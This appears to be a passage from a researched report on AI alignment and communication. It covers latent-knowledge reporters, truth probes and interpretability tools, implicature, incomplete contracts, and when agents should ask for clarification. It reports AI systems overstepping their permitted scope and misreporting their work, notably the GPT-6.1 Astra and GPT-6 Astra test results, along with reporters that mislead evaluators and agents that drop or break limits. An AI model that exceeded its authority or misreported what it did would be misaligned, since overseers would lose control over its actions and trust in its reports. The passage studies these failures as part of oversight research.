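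A system that models the world as atoms is a simple example, because its concepts are finer than human ones. Christiano and colleagues worry more about a system whose concepts are neither finer nor coarser than human ones and may have no short explanation.

### Translating features linearly

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study the case where each human concept is a weighted sum of the system's features. They want to infer what people value from feedback that may rest on false beliefs. They cite an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developers know that an evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the approval as evidence that the evaluator values grasping. The developers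 here use a model of what people believe to correct the feedback, whereas in the vault example such a model allowed the reporter to mislead people.

Let λ(ξ) list how strongly each feature is present in a piece of behaviour ξ, and let ε(o) list how strongly the evaluator believes each is present after observing o. If R lists how much the evaluator values each feature, then

true value of ξ = λ(ξ) · R

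evaluator's score for o = ε(o) · R

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The table is a simplified version of their example about computer code, with invented values of 1 for simplicity, 3 for validity and −5 for a security vulnerability.

| Program | Features present | Features the evaluator believes are present | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Simple, valid | Simple, valid | 4 |
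| B | Valid | Valid | 3 |
| C | Valid, vulnerable | Valid | 3 |
| D | Valid, vulnerable | Valid, vulnerable | −2 |

Suppose the developers have scores only for A, B and C. If they ignore the evaluator's beliefs, they will conclude from B and C that vulnerabilities don't matter. If they allow for those beliefs, they will realise that the scores contain no evidence about how much vulnerabilities matter, so any value fits, even a positive one. Adding D's score settles the value at −5, although the evaluator still misreads C.

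More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted combination of the features that the evaluator believed were present in the examples. Background knowledge can also remove it. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a person looks from below at a small grid with a hand and a button and can't tell some scenes from their mirror images. The feedback can't rule out that this person values a button press more in one scene than in its mirror image. If the developers know that orientation doesn't matter to the person, the ambiguity disappears.

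In practice, the developers have no list of the evaluator's features. Lang and Forré show that they can use the features of an AI system instead if there is a linear translation Ψ such that

Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) and Ψ(ε̂(o)) = ε(o)

for every behaviour and observation, where the hats mark the same quantities expressed in the system's features. For example, the system might distinguish three kinds of vulnerability, and Ψ would add them together. The developers don't need to know Ψ. If it exists, and the scores leave no ambiguity when expressed in the system's features, then any values that fit the scores will rank behaviour correctly.

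But a finer ontology can require more evidence. Program D was enough to determine the value of vulnerabilities in the evaluator's ontology, but in the system's ontology the developers would need an example of each of the three kinds, unless they assumed in advance that all three were equally bad. Lang and Forré prove that replacing the evaluator's true model with a broader one that covers it never reduces the ambiguity.

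Some simple concepts also have no linear translation. Suppose a system has one feature for "the first record shows that the payment cleared" and another for "the second record shows that the payment cleared". The human concept "the records disagree" should equal 1 when exactly one feature is present, so each feature needs a weight of 1. The sum is then 2 when both are present, but it should be 0 because the records agree. Adding a third feature for "both records show that the payment cleared", with a weight of −2, would fix this, but only if the system has that feature.

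Lang and Forré describe their work as theoretical. They propose using large pretrained models to supply the features. They were encouraged by research on sparse autoencoders, which linearly convert a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret.

### Looking inside the system

Since the vault's two reporters give the same answers in training, Christiano and colleagues considered penalising a reporter for how it works.

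| Penalise a reporter that | Why this might favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| is complex | A human simulator needs a model of how a person reasons about everything in the scene | Translating a very large predictor could be more complex still |
| uses a lot of computation | The translator can reuse the predictor's calculations | Simulating a person may be cheap on the training questions |
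| relies on late stages of the prediction | The translator can answer once the diamond has gone, before the predictor has worked out the video | It may be clear that a person will be fooled before it is clear whether the theft will happen |
| works with many different predictors | A human simulator needs only a video, which any predictor supplies | A simulator could recognise the intended predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |

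They saw the most hope in penalising computation, perhaps combined with a check for consistency. For example, suppose tampering happens in two nearly identical scenes but is visible in only one. A reporter that mentions it only in the visible case may be describing what people can see rather than what happened. But they did not think any of these penalties solved the problem.

Another approach is to train a probe to detect truth. Researchers record a model's internal activity while it reads statements that people have labelled true or false, and the probe learns to tell the two groups apart. Researchers can then apply the probe to statements that nobody can check.

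A high score on the labelled statements doesn't prove that the probe detects truth. Suppose popular opinion is right about 950 of 1,000 statements. A probe that detects popular opinion would then be 95 per cent accurate. The researchers could expose it by adding more common misconceptions, but they can only add misconceptions that someone has recognised, so a probe that detects expert opinion would still score well. The reporter in the vault example poses the same problem.

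Burns and colleagues (2022) look for a model's latent knowledge without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. But any consistent person's opinions have the same property, so it doesn't single out the truth. *Still no lie detector for language models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes obstacles to such methods.

Researchers can give a probe a harder test by using a model trained to hide something they know. They can then check whether the probe recovers the right answers when the model's own answers are wrong. Friedl and colleagues recommend such tests and cite work by Mallen and others on "quirky" language models. Success would be encouraging, but weaker evidence about questions that no person can answer.

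A probe usually answers one fixed question. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) train language models, called activation oracles, to explain another model's internal activity in words. An activation oracle is itself a reporter, and it might produce a plausible explanation from general knowledge without using the activity. One check is to swap in activity recorded from a different text. If the explanation stays the same, it wasn't based on the activity.

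In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which uses a tool called the Jacobian lens to identify the concepts a model is ready to put into words. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how each piece of internal activity affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts.

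Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that these concepts occupy a band of intermediate layers. The two neuroscientists helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the work. Their commentary isn't entirely independent, because they discussed the findings with one of the researchers while Anthropic was revising its report, partly in response to their questions.

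In the vault, a lens like this might show that "fake" was active inside the system while the reporter said the diamond was safe, which would be a good reason to stop the plan. The absence of such a warning would be much weaker evidence that the diamond was safe, because most of a model's processing lies outside the part that the lens picks out. The lens also identifies concepts by their effect on words, so it may miss a concept that people have no word for, or show it only as a scatter of related words. An active concept can also be ambiguous, since "diamond" might be active because the diamond is there or because a person would think it is.

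### Teaching people the machine's concepts

People could also learn the system's concepts instead of translating them into their own. Christiano and colleagues imagine AI assistants that help people do science until they understand every trick the vault's system might use. But they warn that training a network to predict may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than developing explanations people can understand. For example, a program that predicts how proteins fold may cost far less to train than one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. A company that had to pay for the explanations as well might fall behind one that didn't.

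Another option is to search directly for the picture of the world that would let people make the best predictions, and have them adopt it. The best picture might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people who used it could predict the video perfectly but couldn't say whether the diamond was safe. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a program that simulates our universe. People might need only a few years to work out which parts of the code correspond to familiar objects, even if discovering the code themselves would have taken tens of thousands of years. But Christiano and colleagues lack an account of how people would know that they had found the right correspondence.

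In a narrower setting, Schut and colleagues have tried teaching chess grandmasters concepts extracted from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. Chess suits this kind of teaching unusually well because the player and the program share a board, rules and a definition of winning, so a grandmaster can try out a new idea and see whether it works. The owner of the vault can't do this, because the owner can't see the outcome.

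Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for concepts that people and language models don't yet share. A new word avoids forcing a concept into a familiar term that only partly fits. But a person who learns the word from 20 examples may apply it differently from the model in new cases, just as two agents that learned "horse" on different farms may disagree about a mule. The audit that Schoenegger and colleagues designed for pairs of agents could expose the difference, but only in cases the person can judge.

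## Why do instructions fail to convey what a principal wants?

An agent that shares its principal's concepts and answers honestly can still do the wrong thing, because an instruction contains only a small part of what the principal wants. A compliance officer who writes "flag the high-risk cases by Friday" doesn't add that the agent should leave the files unaltered, or that it shouldn't phone customers to question them about money laundering. A human colleague would infer both constraints without noticing.

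### How people fill in what is unsaid

The philosopher Paul Grice described how listeners do this in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that people treat conversation as a joint effort and expect one another to follow four maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe is false or have no evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
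- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

A listener infers whatever would make a remark fit Grice's maxims of conversation. In one of his examples, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the garage were shut, so the driver infers that it is probably open. Grice called this kind of unstated meaning an implicature.

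Similar reasoning can help an agent interpret "high-risk". If the department had wanted only the severe cases, it could have written "severe", so its choice of "high-risk" is some evidence that it meant something broader. But the agent can infer this only if it knows which words the department was choosing between. If the department's forms offer only "high-risk" and "low-risk", the department never considered "severe".

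The agent's reply can carry an implicature too. When the execution agent returns 40 cases, a reader who relies on the maxim of quantity will infer that there are no others, although the list contains no such claim.

Grice explained how listeners work out what a speaker means, and Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, in *Grounding in Communication* (1991), explained how people catch misunderstandings. In their account, a speaker says something, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of understanding, such as a nod, an "uh-huh" or a next remark that fits. They continue until both believe they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. If the evidence suggests a misunderstanding, one of them corrects it. In a Marx Brothers exchange, a woman asks Chico where she can get hold of him, and he replies that he is very ticklish. She sees that he has misunderstood and asks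 where he lives.

People also work together to find a good description. In an experiment by Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, pairs had to pick out odd shapes from a set. One speaker first described a shape as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, but by the sixth round needed only "the ice skater".

The effort needed to find and correct a misunderstanding depends on the medium. Face to face, a listener's puzzled look reveals the problem within a second and takes almost no effort. An agent that works alone for six hours may not show how it understood its instructions until it delivers the finished work, and correcting a misunderstanding then means redoing the work. Most of the agent communication protocols that Yuan and colleagues surveyed offer little support for clarification.

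### Incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward function a designer gives an AI system with the contract an employer gives a worker. An ideal contract would specify the payment for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and a court can't verify some of the facts that matter. The parties may also prefer to settle some details later, when they know more. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that gaps in reward functions are also routine and largely unavoidable.

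Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply implied terms. Suppose an employer pays someone for each box they carry across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks round it. If they broke it, they could lose money, their job or their reputation, and they would probably feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

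A general rule such as "disturb as little as possible" can't replace these norms. If the boxes hold equipment that injured people urgently need, the worker should perhaps let the vase break, unless it is sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that common sense in cases like this is largely an ability to predict what a community would punish. A robot would need that ability and a reason to give weight to the prediction.

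Language models have come much closer to meeting the first requirement since 2018. A model trained on human writing can easily predict that people would object to a broken vase. It is less likely to have learned the customs of one bank's compliance department, which new staff learn by watching their colleagues. The second requirement is harder to meet. A court can't fine the model, and the model won't lose future work because of a bad reputation. Its developer can face such penalties and can train the model to avoid what caused them, but only after the damage is done and only if someone traces it to the model.

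A principal can't always close a gap by adding targets. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who argued that paying teachers by test scores may draw effort away from things that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. In that case, a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, a department that rewards its agent for speed may get less careful work.

### When is it worth asking?

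An agent that notices a gap can ask about it. Suppose the agent gives its likelier reading of an instruction a probability of p, acting on the wrong reading costs L, and a question costs c and always brings the right answer. It should ask if

(1 − p) × L > c

If p is 0.8 and the loss is 10 from an error and 1 from a question, acting has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the agent should ask. With these losses, it should ask whenever p is below 0.9. If the loss from an error is 1,000, it should ask whenever p is below 0.999.

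The calculation can go wrong if the agent has not considered the true reading. Suppose the agent wonders whether "high-risk" means severe or concerning, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the department means "likely to interest the regulator". If the agent's two readings share the remaining 70 per cent in the same proportions as before, the more likely one is right only 56 per cent of the time, and acting on it has an expected loss of 4.4. Asking "severe or concerning?" has an expected loss of 4 if a hurried officer picks the nearer option when neither is right, and 1 if the officer rejects both and explains. An open question would make the explanation more likely.

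*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tests research agents on vague queries and sorts their responses into asking for clarification, stating an assumption, and showing no sign of having noticed the vagueness. An agent that asks or states its assumption gives its principal a chance to object, but the principal gets no warning from an agent that does neither.

The agent may also be too confident. If it puts p at 0.95 when it is really 0.8, it expects a loss of 0.5 from acting and doesn't ask, though the true expected loss is still 2. When an error means a loss of 1,000, even a tiny overestimate of p can change the decision. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues that agents risk catastrophe unless the number of queries they make keeps growing in proportion to the time they spend working.

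Finally, the principal may not have formed an intention yet. A question then has no answer to uncover, and the officer may accept whichever option the agent mentions first. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, separates whether users can answer a question from whether the information would help. Suppose only a share r of questions get a useful answer, and the agent otherwise falls back on the reading it considers more likely. In the original example, the expected loss from asking is then 1 + 2(1 − r), which is lower than the loss of 2 from acting only if more than half of the questions get useful answers. An officer who can't define "high-risk" may still be able to judge ten doubtful files, so a draft list could be more productive than a question.

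### Assistance games

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others generalized this kind of decision into what is now called an assistance game. A person and a robot are both rewarded according to the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot therefore has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept correction.

A related model from 2017, the off-switch game, shows how much a correction can be worth. Suppose a robot's plan is worth 5 to the person with probability 0.8 and −15 with probability 0.2. Carrying it out is worth 1 on average. If the robot first lets the person veto the plan, and the person always judges correctly, the average rises to 0.8 × 5 = 4. If the person approves bad plans and vetoes good ones with the same probability e, waiting is worth 4 − 7e, which is still better than acting as long as e is below about 43 per cent.

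The advantage comes from the robot's uncertainty, so the theory fails in the same cases as the simpler calculation. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting. If the person's true reward function is not among those the robot considers possible, further evidence may only make it more confident in a wrong one. The game also assumes the person has a settled reward function and the robot's concepts can express it.

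### Do models ask?

Early chat models rarely asked for clarification. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 replace a teacher, a persuader or someone offering emotional support in recorded conversations. Its replies were on average 77.5 per cent less likely than the human ones to include a clarifying question, a follow-up question or a simple acknowledgement. In the emotional support conversations, people asked for clarification in about 3 per cent of their turns, while GPT-3.5 never did. The researchers also concluded that training on people's preferences widens this gap, perhaps because raters prefer an immediate answer.

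*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied logs of real conversations with chatbots. Users asked for clarification in 6 per cent of their turns and the models in 2 per cent. Human assistants in a set of booking conversations asked as rarely as the models did, so the users' corrections are better evidence of a problem. People corrected a misunderstanding in 18 per cent of their turns with chatbots, compared with 3 per cent with the human assistants, though bookings are simpler than much of what people ask a chatbot.

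The 2025 study also included a test built from 1,740 real prompts. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered directly in 96 per cent of the cases that needed no question, but took the appropriate initiative in only 2 per cent of the others. A small Llama model's overall score rose to 54 per cent when a second program predicted which prompts would cause trouble and told the model to ask. Unaided models averaged 23 per cent. The second program closely resembled the one used to select the test prompts, which probably helped raise the score.

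A model that guesses at a missing detail may keep its guess even after the user supplies the detail. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39 per cent lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. The models' best attempts got only 16 per cent worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. They tended to propose a full solution too soon, fill the gaps with assumptions and then stick to them. Repeating all the pieces at the end raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77 per cent, compared with 93 per cent when it had the whole instruction from the start. These models are now old, and real users might notice and correct a bad assumption sooner than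 the simulated one did.

Tests from 2026 use newer models and longer tasks. *AM-Bench*, a different benchmark from the misbehaviour test suite of the same name, has seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version states everything. In each of the other six, the goal, the context or the limits on the agent's actions are ambiguous or missing. *AM-Bench* tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with tools and context. Nobody answered the agents' questions. The last column estimates the result if each agent that asked a question had then performed as it did with full information.

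| Version of the task | Completed | Kept within the limits | Both | Both, if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stated | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | not applicable |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
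| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers would have helped most when the goal was missing, because agents often noticed the omission and asked about it. They seldom asked about missing limits, because a task looks complete without them and the agent sees only one way to interpret it.

The 4.7 per cent is a harsh score because it penalises agents for breaking rules they never received. A careful employee might guess some of those rules, as the worker guessed the one about the vase, but probably not all. How often agents asked also depended heavily on the harness. Agents asked in 26.6 per cent of runs with one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent with the other three, averaged over the six incomplete versions.

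Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested agents on 69 kinds of maintenance work, such as deleting old branches of a code repository. They varied how clearly the instruction identified the action and its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems. When agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs, depending on the model and harness. Vague targets such as "the old one" caused many of these errors. Agents were almost as willing to act when there were signs that a mistake would be far-reaching, although the rule for asking implies that they should be much more cautious when a mistake would do more harm.

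Training can make agents ask more often. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked a question after 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84 per cent of all cases, vague or complete. But more questions can make each answer less useful. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of requests for permission. Many of those actions were probably fine, but people who approve nearly everything may stop reading the requests.

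### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do without checking back. In some tests, it also gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

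The published reports don't establish whether the model misunderstood its limits or disregarded them. An agent told to "get the system working again" might sincerely think this includes restarting a neighbouring system. The model's inaccurate accounts of its work make disregard more plausible, but an agent can also misreport its work by mistake.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. When a program refuses an agent access to a folder, the refusal may be a fault to work around or a limit to respect. Training that rewards persistence could teach an agent to mistake limits for faults, or to recognise limits and ignore them.

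The evidence of disregard is clearer for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulated cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and then took it anyway. Sometimes it reasoned that the action was harmless, which looks like disregard. At other times it reasoned that nobody had explicitly forbidden the action, which an agent might do if it wrongly assumed that anything its instructions don't mention is allowed. But in some tests the model went ahead even after the instructions had ruled out everything not listed. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently if it recognised the simulation. The results also don't show that GPT-6.1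 Astra acted for the same reasons.

A comparison like the one in *AM-Bench* could help separate the two explanations. Testers would give the model the same tasks with and without complete written limits, and ask it beforehand which actions those limits allow. If it stayed within the limits whenever they were written out, most of the problem would be missing information, which better instructions could supply. If it correctly identified an action as forbidden and then took it anyway, a clearer instruction would not help.

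### Delegation chains

Many agents get their instructions from another agent, which may have got them from a third. Suppose each handover has a 95 per cent chance of preserving what the principal meant, and failures are independent. The chance that the meaning survives five handovers is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

An instruction with several parts is less likely to arrive intact. If it has a goal and three limits, and each part independently has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each handover, the chance that all four parts survive five handovers is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

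Misreadings are unlikely to be independent, because agents built on the same model tend to misread the same phrases. The table shows how much this could affect a single meaning if each handover alone still preserves 95 per cent of instructions.

| Which instructions the handovers distort | Intact after five handovers |
|---|---|
| Different ones each time, with no overlap | 75% |
| Independent of one another | 77% |
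| The same ones every time | 95% |

The first and last rows are the limits for any pattern of failures, so independent failures are close to the worst case. But shared failures are harder to detect. If all the agents misread "high-risk" in the same way, each will confirm the others' reading, and another agent of the same kind will find nothing wrong when it checks.

Failures seem to cluster in the chatbot logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied in 2025. In one set of logs, users signalled a misunderstanding in 12 per cent of first turns, but in 30 per cent of turns that followed such a signal. This may be because some requests are hard to understand, or because one misunderstanding leads to another. If one does lead to another, an instruction that loses a little of its meaning early in a chain could lose more later.

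The figure of 95 per cent is an assumption. When Laban and colleagues gave models an instruction reworded as a single list of bullet points, the models kept 95.1 per cent of their original performance on average, but three of the smaller ones kept only 86 to 92 per cent. This measures task performance after one rewording, so it is only loosely comparable to a handover. If the figure were 90 per cent per handover, the chance of surviving five would fall to 59 per cent.

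Some parts of an instruction are also easier to lose than others. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often dropped or altered the limits a principal had set when they passed on part of a task. Results from *AM-Bench* help explain why nobody would notice, since agents completed about as many tasks with the limits missing as with everything stated. The next agent can finish the job without a spending limit, whereas without a goal it would probably get stuck and might ask about it.

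A question from the last agent in a chain of agents may not reach anyone who knows the answer. The fifth agent will usually ask the fourth, which can reply at once from its own understanding of the task. If the fourth agent never received the principal's spending limit, it may truthfully reply that it knows of none, and the fifth will take this as permission.
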